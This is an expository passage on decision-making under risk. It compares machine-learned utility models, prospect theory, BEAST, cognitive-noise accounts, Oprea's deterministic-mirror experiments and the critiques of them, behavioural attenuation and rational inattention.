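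With this much data they could keep the form of a classical theory and let a neural network find its curves. To learn expected utility, the program passes each payoff through a small network that stands in for u, multiplies the result by the payoff's probability, and adds up. It then converts the values of the two gambles into a predicted share of people choosing A:

P(A) = e^(η·V(A)) / (e^(η·V(A)) + e^(η·V(B)))

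The number η measures how consistently people choose the gamble with the higher value. For example, if η times the difference in value is 1, the formula predicts that 73% choose A. The program compares its prediction with the share who chose A, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the squared error, and repeats this many times. Only the curve can change, so the network always learns a version of expected utility, and the researchers can plot its utility function.

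For prospect theory, a second network learns π. Peterson and colleagues then removed the classical form in stages, ending with an unconstrained network that can combine all the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles in any way. They trained each model on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others.

| Model | Problems in which it predicted the majority's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Learned expected utility | 81.4% |
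| Learned prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

The learned curves have familiar shapes. Extra money adds less and less utility, losses and gains have different slopes, and people give too much weight to low and medium probabilities. But the overweighting was much weaker than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. They also used only trials in which people saw the results of their choices. Someone who sees a 5% chance fail several times in a row may stop overweighting it, so feedback could also have reduced the overweighting.

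Formulas written by theorists predicted choices better than curves learned by neural networks when there was only as much data as in earlier experiments. With more data, the networks predicted better. Peterson and colleagues suspect that small data sets have kept psychological theories simpler than the behaviour they describe.

### How small are the gaps?

Out of 1,000 new problems, learned expected utility correctly predicts the majority's choice in about 814, learned prospect theory in about 823, and the unconstrained network in about 848. Probability weighting, which researchers have studied for forty years, therefore adds about nine correct predictions per 1,000 problems.

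The measure is crude, however. If 52% of people would choose A, a sample of 50 choices will show a majority for B about a third of the time, so no model can reach 100%. The measure also gives the same credit for predicting 51% as for predicting 99% when nearly everyone chose A. Squared error separates the theories a little better. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) reanalyses the same data and reports an error of 0.0488 for predicting the same share every time, 0.0256 for a formula based on expected value, 0.0221 for one based on expected utility and 0.0200 for one based on prospect theory. Comparing average payoffs removes almost half of the error, and prospect theory improves on expected utility by about a tenth. The part of the theory that economists had before behavioural economics therefore accounts for most of what anyone can predict about these choices.

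### The other gamble matters

The largest improvement came when Peterson and colleagues dropped an assumption shared by expected utility and prospect theory, that a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. Letting the utility curve depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble barely helped, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a great deal. Letting it also depend on the probabilities gave a small further gain. People's choices still look roughly like multiplying values by weights and adding the results, but with curves that shift depending on the other gamble. A sure $50 might seem generous next to a possible loss and small next to a chance of $200.

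Their readable model, the mixture of theories, builds this in. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is steeper for losses, and two probability curves, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that overweights small ones. A small network takes both gambles as input and sets how much weight each curve gets. When one gamble dominates the other, the model skips the valuation and predicts that a fixed share of choices will go to the better gamble, much like the discarding step that Kahneman and Tversky described in words. The model comes within a point of the unconstrained network, and readers can see which classical curves it applies to which problems.

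It is less clear that the context effect occurs within individuals. Almost everybody prefers $51 to $50, but if people value some gamble at $51 on average, many of them will still prefer a sure $50. The formula for P(A) uses only the difference between the two average values, so it predicts the same split in both cases. It will therefore fail even if each person values every option separately, simply because people differ in their taste for risk. Problems where one option dominates the other, as $51 dominates $50, were one of the two kinds where the classical models fell furthest behind (the other set a likely loss against high uncertainty). Peterson and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their mixture also predicted individuals better than prospect theory did, with an average squared error of 0.058 against 0.063. That advantage is modest, and some of it would appear even if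 people were merely more consistent when the comparison is easy.

Hong and colleagues searched for a one-line formula that captures the context effect. Their program assembles formulas from payoffs, probabilities and arithmetic operations, keeps those that predict best for their length, and recombines them, while a language model suggests improvements. It found formulas resembling expected utility, with 81.3% accuracy, and prospect theory, with 82.4%. The formula with the lowest squared error, 0.0190, compares the gambles directly and applies different curves depending on which one is ahead. Its accuracy was 81.1%, lower than that of the simpler formula resembling prospect theory, so the best formula depends on whether the measure is squared error or accuracy.

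These rediscoveries are not fully independent, because the instructions addressed the language model as an expert in behavioural decision models, and its training data presumably included many descriptions of prospect theory. The formulas also allow options A and B to have different utility curves, which no classical theory permits.

### Other people, other answers

A model that captures how people choose should predict the choices of people outside its training data. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on the online data and tested them on experiments with students at two Israeli universities, and vice versa. The comparison included BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model of risky choice. Errors below are mean squared errors multiplied by 100, so a score of 1 means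 that a typical prediction misses the true share by ten percentage points.

| Model | Fitted to | Error on student choices | Error on online choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEAST | Students | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network that first learned from BEAST | Students | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Network that first learned from BEAST | Online | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| The same kind of network without BEAST | Online | 1.94 | 1.30 |
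| Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network | Online | 2.01 | 1.33 |

The unconstrained network's predictions were typically off by about 12 points for the online workers and 14 for the students. The network fitted to students was off by only 7 for the students. The comparison is a little unfair because Thomas and colleagues included problems with unknown probabilities and trials without feedback, and the unconstrained network has no input for either. But the other online-trained networks, which had those inputs, also predicted the students' choices less accurately than BEAST did.

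Thomas and colleagues traced much of the difference to the problems with the most obvious answers. When one gamble dominated the other, the share of students choosing the better one was nearly always between 84% and 100%. Among the online workers, it ranged from 62% to 97%. The researchers therefore added two kinds of error to the network fitted to students. In the adjusted model, 27.6% of people guess, and the rest choose as the students did but less decisively, with their log odds multiplied by 0.62. If 95% of students would choose a gamble, reducing the log odds lowers this to 86%, and including the guessers lowers it to 76%. With these two numbers fitted to the online data, the error on new online problems fell from 2.77 to 1.53.

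The 27.6% figure for workers who guessed is the value that makes the model fit, and nobody observed the guessing directly. Some of those people may have found the problems confusing or not worth much effort for 75 cents and a bonus. Still, some of the behavior the networks learned to predict so accurately was probably inattention. The mixture of theories may have the same problem, since it learned its fixed prediction for dominated gambles from the same workers, but Thomas and colleagues did not test it.

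### A process model inside a learning algorithm

The table also shows that networks predicted better if they had first learned from BEAST. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced this method, which trains a network first on BEAST's predictions for made-up problems and then on human choices. The initial training helped even with the large online data set, cutting the error from 1.30 to 1.00.

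Unlike prospect theory, BEAST simulates thousands of people. Each simulated person adds the difference between the gambles' expected values, the difference between their average outcomes in a few mental samples, and random noise. The samples come from four "tools". One treats all outcomes as equally likely, one records only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, one always draws the worst outcome, and one samples fairly and so favours the option less likely to bring immediate regret.

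For the choice between $6 and a 5% chance of $100, the difference in expected value is 5 − 6 = −1. If a simulated person draws a single sample with the first tool, half the time the sample is $100, which adds 94 to the difference, and the person gambles. Otherwise the sample is nothing, which subtracts 6, and the person takes the $6. A group of these simulated people will therefore gamble far more often than the odds justify, even though none of them has a distorted probability curve.

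In 2018 BEAST's developers and others ran an open competition to predict choices in 60 new problems from data on 210 earlier ones. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) scored each entry by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

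| Entry | Equivalent number of people |
| --- | --- |
| Winner: BEAST's predictions and components in a learning algorithm | 23.7 |
| Second place: a behavioural model based on BEAST, with no machine learning | 22.7 |
| Sixteenth place: machine learning with no behavioural theory | 15.2 |

Adding machine learning to a good theory was thus worth about one extra person, and the difference between the top two was not statistically significant. The winning algorithm, now called BEAST-GB, builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it (GB stands for gradient boosting). Its predictions correlated at 0.96 with those of BEAST alone. In a separate comparison on problems with stated odds and no feedback, BEAST scored 15.2, compared with 7.2 for a version of cumulative prospect theory with random error.

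Small data sets favour theory, so large ones are a more demanding test. In the later, published version of the study, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), BEAST-GB predicted two large data sets more accurately than neural networks and dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices in unfamiliar experiments better than direct extrapolation from people's choices in other experiments. This held even where BEAST alone predicted poorly, which suggests that its sampling tools identify useful features of a problem even when the model combines them wrongly.

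BEAST may not be the best account of those features. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, asked how far one-sentence rules could organise each person's choices in the 2018 competition. Three rules did most of the organising: go by the pair of payoffs with the greatest contrast, pick the option whose most likely payoff is better, and avoid the greatest possible regret. The choices of 62% of people were more concentrated on a few rules than prospect theory could account for, and those of 53% were more concentrated than BEAST could account for. But the average excess was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 62% fell to 23% when Seror also allowed for chance in which problems people faced. Two of the three rules compare payoffs across the options, as one would expect if the context effect is real.

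### The economists' case for prospect theory

Prospect theory is nearly complete for lotteries with two known outcomes, but its restrictiveness there is only 0.28. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, introduced the restrictiveness measure and tested the theory's equation only against random valuations that met a few sensible conditions, such as a preference for more money. The learned version must be even more flexible, because its two curves can take almost any shape. Liang suggests measuring how much restrictiveness Peterson and colleagues' models lose as well as how much accuracy they gain.

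But economists already have estimates of prospect theory's parameters. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, drew the parameters from published estimates and scored the predictions without fitting anything to the new data. In this form prospect theory ruled out much more behaviour and kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted. Expected utility kept 85%, but prospect theory still did better overall. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory in which outcomes below a gamble's cash value get extra weight, kept only 3%. This defence of prospect theory is weaker for losses, where the published parameters are less accurate. They also might not suit Peterson and colleagues' problems, where the overweighting of small probabilities was much weaker.

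Prospect theory also transfers to new groups of people better than a flexible algorithm does. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted models to some groups and predicted the cash values that other groups put on lotteries. They divided each model's error by the smallest error any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. In 90% of cases, this ratio was between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory and between 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees. The random forest therefore did as well as prospect theory in good cases but had far larger errors in bad ones.

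The algorithm did worse only when it had to extrapolate to new lotteries. Thomas and colleagues found that models failed for a different reason, because online workers responded differently from students to similar problems. Writing a theory as an equation does little to prevent this kind of failure. BEAST, which states its assumptions about how people choose, did nearly as badly on the online workers as the network fitted to students. To predict the workers' choices, a model would have needed some information about how carefully they were choosing.

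### A computation or a better curve?

A learned utility curve is still an as-if explanation, because the network would have learned the same curve from people who sampled, guessed or followed rules of thumb if they had made the same choices. Peterson and colleagues say that turning their model into an account of mental processes will take human ingenuity.

A model that fits people's choices better can still rule out some of the computations they might be using. If the context effect holds for individuals, people do not value each gamble separately and then compare the two. Many other computations remain possible, including BEAST's mental samples and Seror's contrast and regret rules, and data on how often people choose each gamble in a fixed set of problems may never be enough to tell them apart.

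Expected utility theory and prospect theory, in their usual form, take only payoffs and probabilities as inputs, so they predict that showing people the results of their choices will make no difference when the odds are already on the screen. Plonsky and colleagues note that this feedback makes a large difference. BEAST allows for the effect because it includes learning from experience, although its developers already knew of the effect when they built it.

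In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) think the older theories go wrong here. Erev, who helped create BEAST, and his co-authors propose that people doubt the stated odds, use the description to recall similar situations, and choose what worked best in them. Defenders of prospect theory can reply that its purpose is understanding more than prediction. Erev and colleagues see merit in this argument, but question what one learns from understanding a model that keeps predicting badly. They also concede that a complicated algorithm can win a competition and explain very little.

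An economist might also accept that people doubt the experimenter's odds but still argue that they optimise. Doubt gives them good reason to learn from feedback, and expected utility with uncertain beliefs can describe that. Letting people inspect the device that draws the outcomes would help to separate the two accounts. They should then largely stop reacting to feedback if they were responding rationally to doubt, but continue if they were recalling similar cases out of habit.

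## Lotteries without risk: is risk aversion a calculation error?

An experimenter offers someone a choice between $11.10 for certain and a 58% chance of $20. The gamble pays $11.60 on average, but the person takes the $11.10. Economists usually explain such a choice as a dislike of risk. But the person may have misjudged what the gamble was worth, and a utility curve fitted to the choice would not reveal that mistake.

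### Pulling numbers towards the usual

*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) attributes the cautious choice to cognitive noise, random imprecision in how the mind represents or combines the quantities in a problem. The idea comes from research on perception. People judging at a glance which of two clouds has more dots find 100 against 120 about as hard as 10 against 12. Psychologists explain this by assuming that the brain represents numbers on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, with the same amount of random error at every point.

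People seem to process written numbers in a similar way. They take longer to pick the larger of two numerals when the two are close together on such a scale, and the spread of their estimates of product prices grows in proportion to the price. Khaw and colleagues model quick judgements of whether a gamble is worth more than a sure amount, which people make without doing the multiplication. They do not think that anybody misreads "$20" or would choose $20 over $22.

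In the model, the person first forms an impression of each amount, which misses the truth by a random error of typical size ν on the logarithmic scale. An unusually large impression is more likely to be too high than too low, so the person then moves each impression towards the amounts that are usual in the setting. The size of this correction depends on

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

where σ measures how widely the usual amounts vary. If impressions are precise, β is close to 1 and the person corrects them very little. Noisier impressions lower β and call for a bigger correction. Finally, the person multiplies the corrected prize by its probability, and gambles if the result is larger than the corrected sure amount. Nobody with such impressions could earn more on average by following a different rule, so the person in the model has no dislike of risk at all.

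The person still looks risk-averse, because the correction brings the prize and the sure amount closer together. It raises the ratio between them to the power β. If β is 0.8, which means that the noise is half as large as the spread of usual amounts, a prize of four times the sure amount counts as only 4^0.8 = 3.03 times as much. For a prize X with probability p and a sure amount C, the person gambles half the time when

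p · X^β = C^β, which gives X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

With a 58% chance of winning, a person with noisy impressions gambles half the time when the prize is (1/0.58)^(1/0.8) = 1.98 times the sure amount. Somebody who calculated exactly and cared only about the average would gamble for anything above 1/0.58 = 1.72 times the sure amount. If the sure amount is $11.10, these thresholds are about $21.93 and $19.14. The exact calculator would therefore gamble for the $20 prize, while the person with noisy impressions would take the sure $11.10 more than half the time.

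### The same choice as a matter of taste

A curved utility function can give the same equation. If somebody values a gain of x at x^0.8, they are indifferent when 0.58 · X^0.8 = C^0.8. The exponent now describes how much the person enjoys extra money instead of how well they represent it.

Expected utility theory in its original form has more trouble, because it applies the curve to everything a person owns. Somebody with $10,000 and a square-root utility function would want less than half a cent more than the fair prize of $19.14, because the curve is almost straight over such a small range. The person with noisy impressions wants $2.79 more. The economist Matthew Rabin pointed out in 2000 that a utility curve bent sharply enough to produce such a gap would also make people refuse extremely good bets with larger stakes. Prospect theory avoids this problem by applying the curve to gains and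 losses, but it doesn't explain why people would value money that way.

Khaw and colleagues tested their model on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of up to four times as much. The awkward figures were meant to discourage exact arithmetic. Each problem came up several times in random order, which showed how consistent the students were. If errors are proportional to the amounts, only the ratio of prize to sure amount should matter, so students should gamble on $40 over a sure $20 as often as on $20 over a sure $10. They nearly did, but they responded less sharply to the ratio when the sure amount was $31.40. A model in which people work out the utility of each gain correctly and then add random error fitted the data much worse. In that model, higher stakes should make choices more consistent,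 because the differences in utility grow while the error stays the same size.

This result is better evidence about where the randomness enters than about why people avoid risk. The noise model can fit a student's caution and inconsistency separately because it has two adjustable numbers, σ and ν, but a curved utility function with proportional errors could do the same. Evidence about what happens when the noise varies is more useful. Khaw and colleagues found that students whose choices were more random tended to be more risk-averse. In a replication by other researchers, people who judged numbers less precisely in a separate test tended to be both more random and more risk-averse. Another group of researchers made people more risk-averse by giving them something else to think about while they chose. These findings are hard to explain by a stable taste for safety.

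The model also predicts that the same person will gamble to avoid a sure loss, as Kahneman and Tversky found that people often do, because the correction makes a large possible loss seem smaller relative to a sure one. But the basic model is inaccurate for small probabilities. It implies that people will choose a 10% chance of a prize over a sure amount only if the prize is nearly 18 times as large, when many would accept less than ten times. Khaw and colleagues discuss an extension in which impressions of the probability are noisy too, so a 10% chance can seem higher, closer to more ordinary odds. In a later experiment, reported in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) confirmed Kahneman and Tversky's pattern for both gains and losses. They also found that, for given odds, what people will pay rises with the prize along a straight line on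 logarithmic scales, which is the kind of relationship that noisy coding produces.

### A hundred boxes

The taste and noise explanations lead to different predictions once the risk is gone. A taste for safety makes no difference when every option pays a fixed sum, but a person who has trouble combining a prize with a percentage should still have trouble. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with sets of 100 imaginary boxes. Suppose ten boxes hold $25 each and the rest are empty. In the lottery, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside, so the participant has a 10% chance of $25. In what Oprea calls the deterministic mirror, the experimenter opens all 100, adds up the money and divides by 100, so the participant gets $2.50 for sure. Anyone who values the mirror at more or less than $2.50 is making a mistake that can cost them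 money.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Some saw the lotteries first, and others saw the mirrors first. For each set of boxes, they went down a list of sure amounts that rose by $1 a row and marked the first row where they preferred the money to the boxes.

Participants valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. They overvalued a 10% or 25% chance of winning $25 and undervalued a 75% or 90% chance. They would also pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss and too little to avoid a likely one. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. It was 97% as strong in the mirrors, which had no probabilities to distort.

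Oprea also filled half the boxes with a loss and half with a gain, and asked people how large the gain had to be for them to accept. In the lotteries, people wanted a gain between one and a half and two times the loss. In a mirror, any gain larger than the loss guarantees a profit, but people still wanted a gain much larger than the loss, and this apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong as in the lotteries.

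People who distorted the lotteries more also tended to distort the mirrors more, with a correlation of 0.62. One would not expect this if the first distortion came from taste and the second from carelessness. Oprea classified only 14% of participants as showing the pattern in lotteries alone, as a purely risk-based explanation requires, and 59% as showing it no more strongly in lotteries than in mirrors.

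Difficulty with arithmetic does not seem to explain the errors. Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, even though three quarters of $20 is easy to work out. Oprea thinks that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly and make a rough judgement instead. If so, they are mostly skipping the calculation rather than doing it badly. Changing how people were asked for values altered the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. With students and five times the incentives, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both tasks, and it was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Apparent loss aversion in the mirrors fell to 54%.

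### Did the participants understand the boxes?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data and came to a very different conclusion, which Simonsohn summarised on the blog Data Colada. The instructions included four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about a mirror, and participants had to retry any they got wrong. Three quarters of participants made at least one error. The median participant among those who made none valued the mirrors at the amount they paid out and the lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

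Simonsohn argues that confusion can produce the fourfold pattern, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of how people think. Some participants may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have chosen rows more or less at random, which pulls the average towards the middle of the list. For example, if four participants in five value a mirror correctly and the fifth picks an amount from $0 to $25 at random, the average moves from the correct value towards $12.50.

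| Mirror | Correct value | Average answer | Median answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of $25 | $2.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| 90% of $25 | $22.50 | $20.50 | $22.50 |

The average overvalues small percentages and undervalues large ones, although nobody has distorted anything. The same careless people would also be careless about lotteries, so their answers on the two tasks would be correlated. Carelessness appears to have been common. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing ten full boxes above 90, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who got every question right, 12.4% gave incoherent answers.

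In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors, the mean valuation of every mirror in the fourfold and loss aversion tasks still differs from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries remain correlated. Participants who made only one or two errors show the pattern even at the median. He adds that the questions were meant to teach the rules, not to test understanding, and that errors fell quickly as participants worked through them.

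Oprea's strongest statistic is that about 75% of the wrong valuations deviate in the direction of prospect theory, with or without the people who made errors. But random answers would also produce this pattern. Someone who picks an amount from $0 to $25 at random for a $2.50 mirror will be too high nine times out of ten. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea largely accepts this but argues that it supports his case, because random answers are one of the shortcuts people use when valuing something is difficult, and he designed the mirrors to detect all such shortcuts.

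Oprea's experiment shows that prospect-theory patterns can arise without risk. But the rates of incoherent answers suggest that people answer ordinary lottery questions less carelessly than they answered his, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much of the pattern in earlier studies was error.

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, the economist Peter Wakker (2025) accepts that mirrors can produce the fourfold pattern but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the pattern as rational. They wrote in 1979 that it "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", and they derived it partly from how people perceive brightness and temperature, where there is no risk either. Wakker thinks that complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities as they do, and that Oprea is wrong to treat it as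 a replacement for that weighting.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "preference". Economists usually call any consistent pattern of choice a preference, whereas Oprea uses the term only for what is good for people by their own standards. In his reply to the blog, Oprea also says that the patterns in prospect theory are real, and that he was choosing between two old interpretations of them, as tastes or as shortcuts. Wakker's objection does not settle which interpretation is right.

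Later experiments have produced conflicting results. In a follow-up that Oprea cites, Ferdinand Vieider asked people to choose between two options instead of naming values, and found almost the same choices for mirrors as for lotteries. Such choices are a better test because random answers push the results towards an even split instead of towards prospect theory. But Wu also asked people to choose between two options, with clearer instructions, and found large differences between mirrors and lotteries. His participants gambled more on unlikely gains than on likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, but treated the mirrors of unlikely and likely gains alike.

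*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with more than 4,000 participants. It examined caution over small stakes instead of the fourfold pattern. Some versions of the experiment stressed that the riskless tasks involved no chance, and the main experiment checked after each task whether participants had understood this. Among those who were not confused, caution remained strong in the lotteries but was much weaker in the riskless tasks. This supports Banki and his co-authors' view that confusion is important, though some of the parallel between lotteries and riskless tasks remained.

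### When people are unsure, they adjust too little

Noisy thinking should affect more than gambles. Suppose a worker would ideally respond to a higher piece rate by going from 20 tasks a day to 40. If the worker has only a vague idea of these ideal numbers, they may compromise between their best guess and some familiar figure, such as 30. If the guess gets two thirds of the weight, the worker goes from about 23 tasks to about 37, an increase of about 13 instead of 20. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024) use the title phrase for responses to changing facts that are weaker than a person's own goals call for.

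They ran 30 experiments with 8,200 participants, on decisions that ranged from saving and effort at work to voting and giving to charity. To avoid picking only favourable cases, they asked other behavioural economists to suggest tasks. In each experiment they varied one important fact, such as the interest rate or the wage, and after every decision they asked participants how likely it was that their choice was not the best one. They call this self-reported doubt cognitive uncertainty.

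In 93% of the experiments, people who were less sure of their decisions responded less to the facts. On average, as doubt rose from 0% to 50%, the response fell by a third. Multiplying the incentives by ten made no real difference.

People were usually confident at extreme values where the answer is obvious, such as a wage of zero, and their decisions responded more sharply near those points. This could also explain the probability weighting curve in prospect theory. A 0% or 100% chance is easy to understand, so people should respond strongly to changes near either end and weakly to changes in between.

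The evidence is most convincing for tasks with a correct answer, such as forecasting from stated odds, where people always responded less than they should have, regardless of how confident they said they were. For savings or charity, nobody knows the right response, so the argument depends on the correlation between weak responses and doubt. That correlation could also arise because people who hardly care how much they save respond little to the interest rate and are unsure that their choice was best. Bernheim and colleagues also found an exception to the correlation. Less confident people responded less to changes in the numbers in the riskless tasks, but more in the lotteries.

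### The cognitive turn

These studies belong to a wider change in economics. Enke (2024), in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, classified the behavioural papers that five leading economics journals published from 2000 to 2023. The share about bounded rationality in individual decisions doubled, rising by 20 percentage points. He thinks this happened partly because behavioural economists succeeded in finding departures from the classical model but ended up with a separate theory for each. Researchers now try to trace many of these departures to a few habits of thought. Enke lists five, including noisy approximation, reasoning by analogy and avoiding whatever is hard to evaluate. He admits that this has replaced a long list with a shorter one, and that no single model yet covers all five.

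In *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, Oprea and Woodford (2026) argue that cognitive noise accounts for random choices, doubts about one's own decisions and several well-known biases at once. They also use it to explain why seemingly irrelevant features of a situation change people's choices. If the brain has limited capacity and concentrates it on the values it expects, it will perceive the same amount more clearly in some settings than in others.

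Economists who use these models have adopted a computational view of the mind without giving up optimisation. The decision-maker in Khaw and colleagues' model still maximises an expected value, but uses noisy impressions of the amounts instead of the true ones. Enke notes that much recent work keeps the assumption of maximisation, which much of the older research on bounded rationality abandoned. The models also describe how the mind represents a number but include little detail about the steps that follow. Since nobody observes the noise directly, a modeller can adjust it to fit the data as easily as they could adjust a utility curve. The separate tests of number judgement are valuable because they limit that freedom.

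### Mistake or preference?

An adviser who believes a client's caution is a preference should recommend safe investments, but one who believes it is an error should perhaps explain the odds again or recommend something riskier. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone with the client's information and goals, but a perfect ability to calculate, would choose differently. They prefer this word to "mistake" because a shortcut can save enough effort to be worth using even when it leads to a choice that a better calculator would improve.

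They compared three ways of finding such choices. They studied both caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect. In the common ratio effect, people prefer a sure sum to a larger but uncertain one, then switch to the larger one when the chances of both fall by the same proportion. Expected utility theory rules out this switch.

| Test | What counts as a sign of an improvable choice | Result for caution and the common ratio effect |
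| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension | The person misunderstood the options | Does not attribute them to error |
| Confidence | The person doubts that the choice was best | Attributes their absence to error |
| Matching patterns | The same behaviour appears in a riskless task | Attributes them to error |

The comprehension test missed many choices in the riskless tasks that could clearly be improved, so passing it proves little. The third test, which is Oprea's method, can wrongly flag a risky choice as improvable when people mistake the riskless task for a risky one. Bernheim and colleagues list six possible reasons why choice patterns in the riskless and risky tasks might match, and find that only three imply that the risky choice is improvable. Among people who were not confused, the match that remained came from the other three reasons.

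The confidence test gives its odd result because people who gambled were less sure of their decisions than people who chose the safe option. When Bernheim and colleagues asked why, the most common answer was that nobody could know what the gamble would pay. They take this as evidence that low confidence often reflects the risk rather than doubt about the decision.

Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, repeated the survey with 206 people, and the most common answer was the same. They then asked the people who gave it what they had meant. About three quarters said that the unpredictable payment made it hard to know which option was better for them, which is the doubt that the question was meant to measure. Enke and Graeber also examined Peterson and colleagues' data on online gambles, in which people faced each problem five times. People contradicted themselves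 more often when a gamble's possible payments were further apart. Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence is not a general sign of mistakes. But they do not think that the gamblers' doubts discredit their measure, because economists have not established that caution over small stakes is a mistake.

The two economists suggest that cautious people may be acting on imperfect information about what is best for them, rather than making a mistake or expressing an unusual taste. Both admit they are not certain what share of their own savings should be in equities. If the person who took the $11.10 had imperfect information of this kind, learning that a 58% chance of $20 pays $11.60 on average should make them readier to gamble, whereas someone who simply dislikes risk should still refuse. The test is imperfect because telling people the average may persuade them that it is what they ought to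 care about.

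## Counting coloured balls: a test of the economic theory of attention

A screen shows 100 coloured balls, of which either 49 or 51 are red and the rest are blue. Anyone can find out which by counting. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) paid students for the right answer and set no time limit, but the students were wrong nearly three times in ten. In the noise model of cautious gambling, people's impressions are equally imprecise whatever is at stake. An economist who believes in rational inattention would instead say that most of these students could have counted the balls, but it wasn't worth the trouble.

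Rational inattention is probably the strongest account of limited rationality that still assumes that people maximise. Christopher Sims, an American macroeconomist, began developing it in 1998. Stigler's shopper decided only how many sellers to ask, but Sims's decision-maker also decides what to find out, much as an employer chooses both the length of a job interview and the questions. Economists can therefore derive what people attend to from their goals and the effort of getting information, instead of having to guess it.

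### The price of a yes-or-no question

The usual cost depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a person would need, on average, to settle a matter if they chose the questions well. Two equally likely possibilities take one question and eight take three. If one of two possibilities is already 88% likely, only about half a question's worth of uncertainty is left. In symbols, entropy is

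H = −(p₁·ln p₁ + p₂·ln p₂ + … + pₙ·ln pₙ)

and the cost of looking is

λ × (entropy before looking − average entropy after looking)

where λ is the price of information. With natural logarithms, one yes-or-no question counts as 0.69 units.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how a person who pays this cost will choose. If option i is worth vᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

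P(i) = P⁰ᵢ·e^(vᵢ/λ) / (P⁰₁·e^(v₁/λ) + … + P⁰ₙ·e^(vₙ/λ))

Here P⁰ᵢ is the probability that the person would pick option i before learning anything about the particular case. If nothing favours one option in advance, these terms cancel, leaving the formula that Peterson and colleagues used to turn the values of two gambles into choice shares, with η equal to 1/λ. Economists had long used this formula too, but they usually derived it by adding random errors with a special distribution to people's valuations, and nobody had a good reason for choosing that distribution. Matějka and McKay derive the same errors from the assumption that looking takes effort.

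Suppose red and blue are equally likely to be in the majority, a right answer pays 10, a wrong one pays nothing, and λ is 5. The person should then be right with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%.

| Accuracy | Expected reward | Cost of information | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 88% | 8.81 | 1.64 | 7.17 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 3.47 | 6.53 |

Certainty is better than guessing, but the last few points of accuracy take more effort than the extra reward justifies. If the reward doubles to 20, the best accuracy rises to e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 98%.

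The theory predicts that prior beliefs affect whether people look at the balls, but not how sure they become if they do. Suppose the reward is 10 again, and the person knows beforehand that red has a 60% chance of being in the majority. They should still look until they are 88% sure of one colour or the other. If red has a 90% chance, they are already surer than looking would make them, so they should answer "red" without looking. A single number, λ, determines all of these predictions.

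### Do people look harder when it pays?

Dean and Neligh's first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. Participants earned points, each of which gave them a one-percentage-point chance of a cash prize. In one version, they could take 50 points for certain or choose an option that gave 30 points if 49 balls were red and 52 if 51 were red. They had little to gain from checking how many balls were red. The researchers then added a third option, which gave 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made checking much more valuable, and anyone who found 51 red balls should still have chosen the second option.

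As the theory predicted, adding a third option led more people to choose the second. The share choosing it rose from 20% to 52% when 51 balls were red, and from 28% to 56% across all four versions of the experiment, which had slightly different payoffs. If people saw the screen equally well every time, or if their tastes merely fluctuated, an extra option could only have taken choices away from the others. The experiment had only 28 participants, but the effect was large and few other theories predict it.

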